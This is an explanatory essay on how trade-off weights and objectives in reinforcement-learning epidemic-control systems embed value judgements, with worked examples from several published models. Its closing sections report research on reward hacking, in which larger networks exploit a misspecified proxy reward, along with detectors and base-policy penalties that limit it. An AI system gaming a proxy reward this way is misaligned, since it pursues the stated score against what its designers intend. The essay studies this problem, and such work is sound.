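# Value judgements in the objectives and trade-off weights of epidemic control systems, and who makes them

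## How an epidemic-control objective is built

An epidemic control system is a computer program that recommends when a government should tighten or lift restrictions that reduce contact between people, such as school closures, workplace closures and limits on gatherings. Researchers built many such systems during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most work by trial and error in a simulated epidemic, scoring different ways of responding and keeping whichever scores best. Someone first has to decide what the score measures, which is called the system's objective. The objective determines what counts as harm and how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another.

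Data alone cannot determine an epidemic-control objective. France's first lockdown lasted 55 days in the spring of 2020. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software toolbox for finding lockdown policies, cites estimates that the lockdown cut gross domestic product by at least 10.1% and prevented some 690,000 deaths. Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about whether another month of lockdown would have been worth it, because they make different value judgements about what matters and how much.

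### The simulated epidemic

The simplest simulators are compartment models, which sort a population by stage of infection and move people from one group to the next at set rates. In the common SEIR version people begin as susceptible (S). Those who catch the virus become exposed (E), which means that they carry it but cannot yet pass it on, then infectious (I), and finally recovered (R). Restrictions act on the first of these moves. If N is the size of the population, then

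new infections per day = b × S × I / N

where b, the transmission rate, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Suppose b is 0.5 and people stay infectious for four days. Each early case then infects two others, and the epidemic grows. Restrictions that cut b in half bring this down to one other, and the growth stops.

Modellers add groups as they need them. The model in EpidemiOptim covers the 12.3 million people of the Paris region and has extra groups for hospital patients and undetected cases. *Should the COVID-19 lockdown be relaxed or intensified* (Buratto, Muttoni and colleagues, 2022) lets the death rate rise with the number of people infected, to represent crowded hospitals. Agent-based models simulate each person separately, with a home and a daily routine. The choice of simulator limits the objective, because a score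 can only include what the simulator tracks. A model without age groups, for example, cannot separate a burden on children from a burden on pensioners.

### Training a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes it with three signals. The state is the information available at each step, which in epidemic control is the numbers of cases and hospital patients and the restrictions already in force. The action is the level of restrictions the program chooses for the next day or week. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. Training produces a learned policy, a rule that maps every state to an action.

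In EpidemiOptim, a step is one week, the action is lockdown or no lockdown, and each run of the epidemic lasts a year. One of its methods trains a neural network to predict the total future cost of each action from each state, and the policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The predictions are poor at first but improve as the program compares them with what happens in the simulator over a million simulated weeks, or roughly 19,000 years.

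Two settings determine how far ahead the total reaches. The horizon is the last day whose consequences count. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With weekly steps and a γ of 0.99, a death a year from now counts for about 59% of a death this week.

According to Sutton and Barto, the reward in reinforcement learning is always a single number. This is easy to arrange for a chess program, which can count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. But an epidemic and the response to it both cause several kinds of harm, so a designer who wants to use reinforcement learning has to add those harms together.

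### From two harms to one score

The technical name for this step is scalarisation, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

reward = − w₁ × health harm − w₂ × cost of restrictions

Here w₁ and w₂ are the trade-off weights. Only their ratio affects the choice of policy, because doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the designer measures health harm in hospital admissions and restrictions in days, then w₂ divided by w₁ is the number of admissions that change the score as much as one day of restrictions. Decision analysts call this exchange rate a value trade-off, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

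An invented town with two candidate policies illustrates the ratio's effect. The strict policy leads to 200 admissions and 60 days of restrictions, and the light policy leads to 600 admissions and 20 days of restrictions.

| Policy | Admissions | Days of restrictions | Score if one day equals 5 admissions | Score if one day equals 20 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 60 | −500 | −1,400 |
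| Light | 600 | 20 | −700 | −1,000 |

The strict policy avoids 400 admissions but requires 40 more days, which is ten admissions avoided per extra day. The strict policy is therefore "optimal" at any exchange rate below ten admissions per day, and the light policy is "optimal" at any rate above ten. The virus, hospitals and forecasts are the same in both columns, and only the exchange rate differs.

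The same reversal occurs with real data. Young, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of school closures during an Omicron epidemic in Hong Kong*, fitted an SEIR model to hospital and death records from early 2022. They then searched for the infection levels at which the city should have closed primary schools, closed secondary schools or started daily rapid tests for pupils. They scored plans on a weighted combination of infections, deaths and disruption, and repeated the search with the weights changed in steps of 0.1. When disease had more than 60% of the weight, the best plan used all three measures at the strictest setting, starting them once 0.1% of the relevant population was infectious. When disease had less than 40%, the best plan was daily testing without closures.

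The choice of disease measure also mattered. With 40% of the weight on disruption, the best plan closed secondary schools if infections weighed more than deaths and kept them open if deaths weighed more. Closing them spares teenagers many infections but does little for old people, and people over 80 accounted for about 70% of the deaths. Within "disruption", Young and colleagues weighted missed school days against testing days at 8 to 2. They say this fits local preferences, but they cite a Reuters story about a plan to test all residents, which is weak evidence of what Hong Kong's parents would choose. They also tested other ratios.

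*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that if a slight change to the reward leads to a very different policy, the reward is poorly specified and the researchers have not found the best policy. Publishing results for the whole range of weights, as the Hong Kong study does, is a reasonable response. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) similarly recommends training one policy if the user's preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, and otherwise training several and letting the user pick.

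A plain weighted sum also assumes a constant exchange rate, so the hundredth day of restrictions counts as much as the first, even though people's savings and patience run down over time. Buratto and colleagues instead make the cost of a lockdown proportional to the square of its intensity, arguing that each additional closure costs more as closures spread through a connected economy. Going from half to full intensity then costs three times as much as going from none to half.

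### Where value judgements enter

Zachreson, Miller and Savulescu (2025), in *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling*, call objective functions a "conceptual bridge" between epidemic models and public health ethics. The weights are the obvious place to look for ethics in the formula, but a designer makes value judgements in at least seven places:

- Which harms count: a score made up of deaths and lost income gives no weight to loneliness or missed schooling.
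- Whose harms count: a total can hide the fact that lockdowns often fell hardest on families with children and on people who could not work from home, a burden that *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* (2024) describes.
- Which proxy stands in for each harm: a designer who cannot measure loss of livelihood has to use something measurable, such as retail sales or days of lockdown.
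- Which units and which normalisation: dividing each harm by some typical value before adding them up changes the exchange rate just as a change of weight would.
- Which weight each harm gets: this is the exchange rate in its open form.
- Which horizon and discount factor apply: harm after the last day costs nothing, and harm shortly before it may cost little.
- Which penalty applies when patients exceed hospital capacity: the designer decides how bad an overrun hospital is, over and above the deaths that it causes.

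*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers and tabulates the proxies in six that weigh health against livelihoods. For health, the papers use infections, deaths, hospital patients or years of healthy life lost. For livelihoods, one uses lockdown days, another retail sales, and a third the gap between the trips people want to make and the trips they can make. Each proxy leaves somebody out. Retail sales, for instance, don't count the unpaid hours a parent spends teaching a child at home. Sutton and Barto illustrate the general danger of proxies with a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may find a way to take them but lose the game.

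Normalisation is easier to overlook. Colas and colleagues combine deaths and lost output through a mixing weight, β:

cost = (1 − β) × deaths / 65,000 + β × euros lost / 1 billion

The divisors are meant to bring the two quantities into similar ranges, but they also put a price on each death. At a β of 0.5, which looks neutral, 65,000 deaths weigh the same as €1 billion, so one death counts for about €15,400. At 0.2, it counts for about €61,500. Colas and colleagues provide a slider for β because they think decision makers should choose it, but the divisors were already set.

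Their results are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. A full year of lockdown costs about €150 billion in their model. At a β of 0.1, the formula would assign 15 to that year and less than 1 to all the deaths that the simulated epidemic could cause, so the policy with the lowest total would hardly ever lock down. Yet they report that their trained policy always locks down when β is below 0.2 and never does when it is above 0.8. Perhaps the code scales the costs differently from the text. Either way, a decision maker who moved the slider could not tell from β alone what price on a life it implied.

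The choice of horizon can reverse a recommendation, just as the choice of weights can. Buratto and colleagues asked how a government should change its lockdown on the day a vaccine is approved, if vaccinating everyone takes about ten months. If the horizon is a year or more, it is best to tighten the lockdown for a while, so that more people get vaccinated without catching the virus first, and then relax it earlier. It is best to loosen the lockdown on the day of approval if the horizon is six months, because much of the benefit of tightening would come after the horizon ends. This happens even though their objective includes a penalty for people still infected on the last day. They link this result to elections, because a government that looks only as far as the next vote has a short horizon.

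Designers sometimes choose the horizon for practical reasons rather than as a value judgement. *Using mobility data in the design of optimal lockdown strategies* (2021), based on data for England, notes that a short prediction horizon misses long-term consequences while a long one makes the computation harder. As a partial remedy, Colas and colleagues recommend withholding the date from the learning program, so that it cannot learn to let infections rise in the final weeks of a run.

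*Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (2025) gives a typical objective that accounts for hospital capacity. It sums three penalties: one for the distance between current infections and a tolerable long-run level, one for the restrictions themselves, and a fixed one whenever infections exceed the level that health care can bear. The fixed penalty is the same however far infections exceed that level, and an optimiser will select a policy that incurs it if avoiding it would add more to the total. If a day of overrun hospitals adds 50 points and preventing it takes one more day of restrictions at 60 points, the policy with the lowest total lets the hospitals overflow.

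*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that designers should not express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. The alternative is a cap, though somebody still has to choose the limit. One version of EpidemiOptim accepts upper limits on total deaths or on economic loss and chooses only among actions that it predicts will respect them, as long as any such action exists.

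### Reward functions in thirteen published systems

In their scoping review *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (June 2026), Bolshov and Chumachenko looked for peer-reviewed studies in which a program trained by reinforcement learning with neural networks chooses the restrictions. They found thirteen by searching 512 records and some reference lists. Eleven have reward functions that trade the severity of the epidemic against socio-economic cost. The other two reward only the suppression of infection, but both work within a fixed budget, so the size of the budget sets the trade-off. In one of them, the budget is two, four or six weeks of school closure.

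Most of the eleven studies represent the economy crudely, as a penalty on how long or how strict a lockdown is, with little connection to real economic indicators. The penalty is the same whether or not the state replaces lost wages, although wage replacement matters greatly to the people who stay at home. Prioritising the economy can also lead to strict lockdowns. In one of the studies, a simulation of 500 people over 50 days, prioritising either health or the economy produced strict lockdowns until infections had fallen, while prioritising a psychological factor produced minimal restrictions. The fixed horizons in the thirteen studies run from 28 days to 50 weeks, too short to capture most of the effects of a lost school year on a child.

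Bolshov and Chumachenko report that the learned policies reduced infections, deaths or time in lockdown more than hand-written rules and past government strategies did. Part of that advantage comes from the training method, since a policy trained to maximise a score will tend to beat a rule that nobody tuned to that score. One of the thirteen studies reports only the score and gives no figures for infections or deaths. The count of eleven in thirteen also can't be generalised to the whole field, because the search terms favoured agent-based models. The review probably missed many studies that use compartment models, and EpidemiOptim is not among the thirteen.

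Bolshov and Chumachenko warn in their review that policies trained on idealised models may fail in real-world use when people change their behaviour in ways the simulator did not include, for example when they tire of the rules. They find that the studies mostly reduce ethical questions to "balancing weights in a multi-objective reward function" and offer few ways of holding anyone accountable for an automated decision. They want such systems to support decisions, not enforce them. They also call for tests with epidemiologists and public-health agencies during live outbreaks, when data arrive late and the public may not comply.

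## Weights chosen by the developers of a system

The quickest way to get trade-off weights is for a system's developers to choose them. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020) for PandemicSimulator, a simulated town in which a program learns when to tighten and lift restrictions. The team included AI researchers, mostly from Sony AI, and epidemiologists from the University of Texas at Austin. They released the simulator as open-source software, and later researchers have run their own experiments on it.

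### A town of 1,000 people

The town has 1,000 inhabitants, 300 homes, five offices, one school and one hospital, along with shops and hair salons. Each inhabitant has an age, a household and a daily routine, and can catch the virus from people they meet. At the end of each day the program receives test results and the number of hospital patients, but not the true number of infections. It then tightens restrictions by one stage, loosens them by one stage or leaves them unchanged. A run lasts 120 days.

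Kompella and colleagues score each day as follows:

reward = − 0.4 × (patients above capacity / 10) − 0.1 × (stage^1.5 / 8) − 0.02 × (stages moved)

The first term counts critically ill people beyond the hospital's capacity of 10. In the second term, 8 equals 4^1.5, so the penalty for a day at stage 4, the strictest, is exactly 0.1. The penalty for one patient above capacity is 0.04 per day, so a day at any stage can be converted into an equivalent number of patients above capacity.

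| Stage | Main restrictions | Cost per day | Equivalent number of patients above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay at home, limits on large gatherings | 0.0125 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Masks, some distancing, school and hair salons closed | 0.035 | 0.9 |
| 3 | More distancing, no gatherings | 0.065 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Offices and non-food shops closed as well | 0.1 | 2.5 |

A day at stage 4 carries the same penalty as 2.5 patients above hospital capacity, and eight times the penalty of a day at stage 1. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 closes the town's only school and adds about 0.023 to the daily penalty. This increase, which also covers masks and distancing, is slightly more than half the penalty for one patient above capacity.

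The third term is meant to discourage frequent changes, but it is small. If the town drops from stage 4 to stage 3 for two days and then goes back, the two changes add 0.04 to the total penalty and the lighter restrictions subtract 0.07. The total therefore falls, as long as the hospital doesn't overflow as a result. This would mean reopening every office for two days and then closing them all again. The learned policy switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 for a while around day 40, and Kompella and colleagues responded by testing it with changes allowed only every three days or every week.

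The exchange rate also depends on the number of beds that Kompella and colleagues gave the town. They describe the capacity as intensive-care beds, but they took the number from French Red Cross guidance that recommends 8 to 11 hospital beds per 1,000 people. Most countries have less than one intensive-care bed per 1,000 people. With a capacity of one bed, the daily penalty for each patient above capacity would be 0.4 instead of 0.04, and a single patient without a bed would count four times as much as a day at stage 4.

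The health cost has no separate term for deaths or for illness that the hospital has room to treat. If everyone in the town caught the virus, but slowly enough never to fill the hospital, the health cost would be zero, even though the simulator gives hospital patients aged 65 and over a 23% chance of dying. A death can reduce the cost, because the dead no longer count as critically ill. A patient above capacity who dies after three days adds 0.12 to the total, while one who recovers after ten days adds 0.4. The program can't choose who dies, so this is more an accounting flaw than a practical danger, but it shows that the score is only a loose measure of what people fear from an epidemic.

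The discount factor is another value judgement. Kompella and colleagues set it to 0.99 with daily steps, so a patient without a bed on the last day of the run counts about 30% as much as one on the first day. They list the factor among the technical settings of the learning algorithm.

The developers call the mapping from stages to costs "arbitrary" and expect policy makers to replace it with measured economic costs if the simulator guides a government. But economic data can only fill in the second term. If a finance ministry worked out that a day at stage 4 costs the town €50,000, somebody would still have to decide how many patients without a bed justify that cost. The developers' caveat also doesn't cover the weight on patients or the missing term for deaths.

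Other parts of the simulator received more scrutiny than the reward weights. A table of settings vetted by epidemiologists covers contact rates, test errors and the frequency of house parties, with a source or the words "our best guess" for most of them, but it leaves out the weights. The ethics statement says that local experts should help calibrate the simulator and that policy makers should be fully informed of its assumptions, but it does not mention the weights either.

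Kompella and colleagues compared the learned policy with the best of their hand-written rules. That rule goes to stage 4 once ten people are infected, stays there for 30 days and then spends ten days at each lower stage. Under the formula, its restrictions carry a penalty of about 4.3, the same as leaving ten patients without a bed for almost eleven days. Kompella and colleagues report that the learned policy was better "across all metrics", and Bolshov and Chumachenko list lower deaths among its advantages. This supports using hospital capacity as a proxy, because the simulator makes patients without a bed more likely to die, so protecting the hospital also saves lives. The comparison does not justify the specific weight of 2.5 patients per day of lockdown, since policies trained with a weight of one patient or ten might have beaten the same rule.

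### Other weights set by hand

Other developers have chosen very different exchange rates. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020) trained one of the earliest systems, which decides each week which of 100 simulated places to lock down (*Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*). Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020) restricted the movements of a simulated population of 10,000 (*Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*).

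*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses between no measures, social distancing and lockdown by simulating the next 12 to 14 days under each. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained on a model fitted to the first wave in the United Kingdom.

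| Developers | One day of the strictest measures costs as much as | Reason given for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Kompella and colleagues | 2.5 patients above capacity in a town of 1,000 | None for the hospital weight; stage costs "arbitrary" |
| Khadilkar and colleagues | One infection, or 0.4 of a death, in a place of about 100 people | None, but users can change them |
| Ohi and colleagues | More than 60 deaths with 10 active cases, about three with 50 | To give priority to deaths, and to health over the economy once cases are high |
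| Beregi and Parag | About 580 daily infections above or below a target | To separate lockdown clearly from distancing; infection weight tuned for performance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown, as the paper gives no values | Economic term rescaled to match the health term |

Khadilkar and colleagues assign a weight of 1.0 to each day of lockdown, 1.0 to each infection and 2.5 to each death. Liu and colleagues repeat these weights in their 2026 review, but the weights are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the place under lockdown. The simulation spreads 10,000 people over 100 places, so locking down an average place of 100 people for two and a half days counts as much as one death. The longer working paper of the same title (2020) divides the penalty for each step by the population of the place. This does not change the relative weights within a place, because the division applies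 to lockdowns, infections and deaths alike.

The penalty for locking down 200 people is therefore no larger, relative to that for a death, than the penalty for locking down 50. This probably helps to explain why the learned policy locks down large places at much lower infection rates than small ones. At any given infection rate, a large place has more infections to prevent, and locking it down carries the same penalty. Khadilkar and colleagues present the pattern as a sign that their algorithm is not a black box, but it may result more from the weights than from how epidemics spread.

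They also describe their method as independent of population size, which is true of the learning algorithm but not of the exchange rate between deaths and lockdown. The working paper applies the method to a simulated India divided into districts. In a district of a million people, weights of 1.0 for lockdown and 2.5 for a death would equate one death with 2.5 million person-days of lockdown, compared with 250 in the small network. The unit of time is also uncertain. The published article applies the lockdown weight to each day, but the working paper's formula for a weekly step includes it only once, which would make a death equal to two and a half weeks of lockdown.

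The weight on deaths has little influence on the score, which is mainly a trade-off between infections and lockdowns. At most about 2% of infected people die in the disease model, so 100 infections count for 100 points and the resulting deaths for no more than 5.

Ohi and colleagues use a formula with a changing exchange rate:

reward = E × e^(−8A) − 5D

Here E is economic activity as a share of normal, A is the percentage of the population with an active infection, and D is the share that has died so far. The exponential shrinks the value of economic activity as active infections rise. Once more than 0.82% of the population has an active infection, that value is so small that the economy no longer matters. Ohi and colleagues suggest setting this threshold at the share of people for whom a health system can guarantee treatment.

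The developers say they chose a weight of 5 for deaths to prioritise them. But a lockdown cuts E from about 1 to 0.25, while a single death among 10,000 people lowers the reward by only 0.0005 per day. The death counts again on every later day, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the total is still only 0.005. With ten active cases, a day of lockdown directly lowers the reward by more than 60 deaths would. It is hard to describe this as prioritising deaths, and the developers may not have noticed it, since seeing it requires working through the formula with the discount factor.

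Beregi and Parag give a day of lockdown a weight of 0.15 and a day of distancing a weight of 0.01, a ratio of 15 to 1. They cite research that puts the ratio at five or six, but say they chose a larger one to distinguish the two measures more sharply and get clearer qualitative insights. The weight on infections came from an automatic search for the settings that gave the best control when case data were perfect. The search produced 0.00026 per infection for COVID-19 and 0.00065 for Ebola. An Ebola infection therefore counts only 2.5 times as much as a COVID-19 infection, although Ebola kills around half of the people who catch it.

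Their objective also penalises too few infections. The health penalty is the distance from a target, which is 5,000 new infections per day in the COVID-19 simulations, so 4,000 infections are penalised as much as 6,000. A day with no infections would add a penalty of 1.3, almost nine times that of a day of lockdown. Engineers often design controllers to hold a quantity at a set level, and Beregi and Parag note that a target of zero would represent a policy of elimination. Any other target, though, penalises a day without infections, in addition to any penalty for restrictions.

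Zhang and colleagues add a health reward to an economic one. The economic reward starts from the number of people able to work and subtracts the costs of testing, quarantine and lockdown. The health reward is

new recoveries − ω₁ × new infections − ω₂ × new severe cases − ω₃ × new deaths

The developers published their code, but the paper does not give the values of ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ or of the economic coefficients. A reader of the paper alone therefore cannot tell whether a mild infection that ends in recovery would raise the health reward. It would if ω₁ were below 1, because each recovery earns one point.

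### The defence that the weights are only illustrative

Several of these developers say that users should replace the weights. Kompella and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and Khadilkar and colleagues say in a footnote that their costs "can be tuned". This is a good defence of the weights as test inputs, because a learning program needs some reward to run, and one that fails with invented weights is unlikely to succeed with carefully chosen ones.

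The defence also holds for findings that don't depend on the relative weights. Beregi and Parag's main results are that late reporting leads to much higher peaks of infection, and that Ebola is easier to control than COVID-19 because it spreads more slowly. Neither should change much if the weight on lockdown is five times the weight on distancing instead of 15 times. In their model, distancing alone cannot stop COVID-19 from growing, so the algorithm has to use lockdowns with either weight.

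Their finding that the algorithm is "notably more economical" than two simpler strategies depends more on these weights. Both simpler strategies alternate between full lockdown and no restrictions, and only the new algorithm can use distancing, so a lower cost for distancing favours the algorithm. For example, under their weights an invented plan with 40 days of lockdown and 60 of distancing costs 6.6, while one with 48 days of lockdown alone costs 7.2. If distancing cost a fifth as much as lockdown, the mixed plan would cost 7.8, more than the lockdown plan. The algorithm may well be cheaper at a realistic ratio too, but the size of its advantage depends on a ratio that they exaggerated on purpose.

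A policy is optimal only under a particular reward function, but Ohi and colleagues did not keep to this meaning. They compared five versions of their program that differed in how many past days it could take into account. The version with 15 days of memory earned the highest total reward, because it kept the epidemic going for longer and collected economic reward on every extra day. They nevertheless called the version with 30 days optimal, because it ended the epidemic quickly with the fewest infections and deaths. This was a sensible choice, but it departed from their own reward function. A health ministry that retrained the program with the same formula would be optimising for total reward, not for the criteria the researchers used to make their final choice.

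Neutral-sounding names for weights can mislead in the same way. *Modeling and Optimization of Epidemiological Control Policies Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, 2024), a secondary-school student's project, calls one hand-set pair of weights "unbiased" and another "economically-biased", though neither is a neutral baseline. After an initial lockdown, the first pair led to cycles of three days of lockdown and one day without restrictions, and the second to cycles of ten days of lockdown and 20 days without restrictions.

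Claims that a policy would have done better than the measures actually taken look safer, because they can hold whatever the weights are. If a policy leads to fewer infections and a smaller economic loss, people who care about only those two things can prefer it without deciding how much of one to trade for the other. Zhang and colleagues make such a claim. In their simulation, the learned policy leads to about 300,000 infections and an economic loss of 10.25%, compared with 2.9 million infections and a loss of 36.61% for the measures the United Kingdom took.

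But the economic loss is itself a weighted sum. It measures how far the economic reward falls below its level without an epidemic, so it depends on the coefficients for testing, quarantine and lockdown, which the paper does not print, and is not a share of national income. The comparison is also unfair to the government of the time, because Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a model fitted to data up to May 2020 and let it test people and trace contacts at rates that the country could not have reached in February. Much of the gain came from acting a month earlier, which would have been good advice under almost any weights. The epidemic began to shrink at the end of February under the learned policy and at the end of March in the reconstruction of real events, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2.9 million infections to the month's delay.

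Beating a past policy also doesn't settle which of the many better policies to choose. Khadilkar and colleagues compared their learned policy with a rule that locks down any place where more than 5% of people have symptoms. The learned policy had a higher peak of infections but fewer lockdowns and a shorter epidemic. Whether that is an improvement depends entirely on how much weight the peak gets relative to lockdowns and the epidemic's length, so choosing the weights here amounts to a political decision.

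The defence depends on users changing the weights, and the developers do not make this easy. Khadilkar and colleagues call their algorithm "ready for use" and aim it at policy makers who know epidemiology but not necessarily control theory. Such a user could easily leave the weights as they are, or move from a network of small places to one of large districts without realising that this changes how heavily a death counts. New weights also require new training, and the main version of Ohi and colleagues' system took nearly ten days to train.

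Caveats also tend to get lost when others summarise the results. In their review's results table, Bolshov and Chumachenko report that Kompella's learned policy outperformed the hand-written rules, but they don't give the exchange rate between health and economic costs. Elsewhere they warn that simplified economic costs make the studies hard to compare.

Besides adding a caveat, developers could test how much the learned policy depends on the weights they chose. Kompella and colleagues tested how their simulated epidemic responds to changes in the spread rate, the contact rates and the size of gatherings, but they report no such test for the reward weights. Training took about four hours for the town of 1,000, so two more runs, with the hospital weight halved and then doubled, would have taken about a working day. Policy makers could then have seen which parts of the learned policy depended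 on that weight.

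## Experiments in which political cost was left out of the objective

Alignment researchers soon also used the simulated town of Kompella and colleagues to study reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated reward but badly on the intended one. This is a central problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. An epidemic simulator suits this work because a designer can easily misjudge one of the harms or leave one out.

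*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines two rewards for each task. The program trains on the "proxy reward", and the researchers use the "true reward" only to grade the result. In one task, a program controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is a short average commute. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic never had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck. Few people would dispute that this is a failure, but the result of the epidemic task is much harder to judge.

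### Wrong weights, wrong concepts, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulators and sorted the faults into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic:

- Misweighting: the proxy contains the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A designer who wants short commutes and low emissions might penalise hard acceleration too lightly.
- Ontological error: the proxy captures a concept with the wrong quantity, such as average speed in place of commute time.
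- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Five of the nine faults lowered the true reward. They were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope.

Misweighting looks fairly harmless in these counts, but they depend on a thin distinction between misweighting and ontological errors. Pan and colleagues class a missing political cost as an ontological error, but leaving a term out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the omission could just as well count as the most extreme misweighting possible.

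### The two epidemic experiments

In the simulated town, the true reward combined health, economic and political costs. Pan and colleagues trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy reward, using size as a rough measure of how thoroughly a network can search for a high score.

The paper's first proxy penalised the health cost too lightly, but the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. This may be because an unchecked epidemic makes so many people critically ill that even a reduced penalty outweighs the cost of restrictions. The paper doesn't state how far the penalty was from its proper value, so we can't tell from this result how large an error it would take to lower the true reward in the town.

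The second proxy included health and economic costs but left out political cost. Beyond a certain neural network size, the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller networks.

The larger network tightened restrictions much sooner than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues nevertheless classed it as misaligned, because restrictions were high when the public could see few signs of infection. They argue that enforcing restrictions under those conditions "may foment public unrest".

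Many epidemiologists would call this behaviour good epidemic control. It would probably have scored well in Kompella and colleagues' study, because their original reward has no political term.

A further experiment by Pan and colleagues is consistent with this. They raised the rate of random testing, which gives the program a more accurate picture of how many people are infected. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Better information could lead to a worse policy if the true reward penalises acting before illness is visible, since a program with more test results can spot an outbreak sooner.

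Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misaligned policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy's daily choices with those of a small network that people have already approved. One of the researchers had labelled 13 epidemic policies according to their true reward, seven as acceptable and six as problematic. Three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best detector measures only how much a policy differs from the approved one, so it would also flag a policy that differs because it is better.

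### Whether political cost belongs in the reward

The larger network did badly on the true reward because Pan and colleagues decided to include political cost in it. The simulation didn't produce any unrest. They cite one article on the political economy of the pandemic for the claim that early restrictions may cause unrest, and they describe political cost in words without giving a formula or a weight.

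In another task, a simulator of diabetes treatment, Pan and colleagues made the patient's health risk the proxy and the cost of treatment the true reward, arguing that a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan. Two later papers, discussed below, use the same simulator but make health the true reward and money the proxy. A policy that protects health at high cost is therefore reward hacking in the first paper and close to ideal in the other two.

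There are still good reasons to count political cost. People who lose income or schooling to a restriction have some claim to a reason they can check, and a government that acts on a forecast alone asks for a lot of trust. Restrictions also work only if people follow them. If people lose patience in the second week, over a threat nobody can see, they may no longer comply in the tenth. Riots would also be harmful regardless of their effect on the number of infections.

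The main argument against including the term is that it may penalise effective prevention. When early restrictions work, hospitals never fill, so the evidence that would have justified the restrictions never appears. Deducting points for restrictions imposed while intensive care is quiet therefore favours programs that wait. If infections double every five days, a delay of 15 days means eight times as many infections when the restrictions start. Intensive-care numbers are a particularly late signal, since patients usually become critically ill a week or more after infection.

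Whether a public-health system should minimise political cost also depends on who bears it. The term covers both the votes a governing party loses and the resentment of people who live under rules they consider pointless. Most people would not want the system to minimise the lost votes, but the case for minimising resentment is much stronger.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Whether early restrictions reduce compliance later is a question about behaviour, so it belongs in the simulator. A modeller could let simulated people ignore the rules more often when they see no illness around them, and correct the assumption as evidence comes in. The program would then avoid early restrictions only if they backfired. Somebody may also object on grounds of consent, holding that a government shouldn't close schools without evidence the public can see, even if closing them would work. Data on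 compliance can't refute that view. It is a value judgement, so it belongs in the reward, with a weight that the decision maker has approved. A single penalty for "political cost" mixes the prediction with the value judgement and makes both hard to examine.

A fixed penalty also leaves out the government's influence on public opinion. A health ministry that publishes test results and explains its forecast may be able to impose restrictions early at a lower political cost than one that announces a closure overnight.

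Whichever side is right about political cost, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that leaving a term out of the reward may make no visible difference in tests of a weak model but abruptly change how a stronger one behaves. A ministry that tried a small model and liked its recommendations would therefore have little basis for trusting a larger one trained on the same reward.

### Keeping the policy close to past practice

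Later researchers kept political cost in the true reward and looked for ways to limit the damage when a designer forgets it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare new policies with a base policy, which is an existing way of acting. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy leads to. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. For the simulated town, the base policy is a network trained to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and the strategies of real governments.

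Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy:

score = proxy reward − λ × distance from the base policy

The distance compares the situations that the two policies bring about. To estimate it, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's runs from those of the base policy. A day that the base policy would almost never produce, such as one with strict rules and empty intensive-care wards, then costs points. In their theory, the right strength for the penalty is

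λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and σ measures how much the proxy reward varies under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.6 the strength is 0.8σ, and with a correlation of 0.95 it falls to about 0.3σ. A designer who trusts the proxy more can let the program stray further.

A more common method penalises unusual actions instead of unusual situations. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is too weak for long tasks, because small differences in daily choices can add up to a very different outcome. Their results for the town support this. Each figure is the median of five training runs using each method's best penalty strength.

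| What the program optimised | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | −29.57 |
| Imitation of past strategies (the base policy) | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward with a penalty on unusual actions | −12.20 |
| Proxy reward with a penalty on unusual situations | −10.24 |
| True reward | −2.65 |

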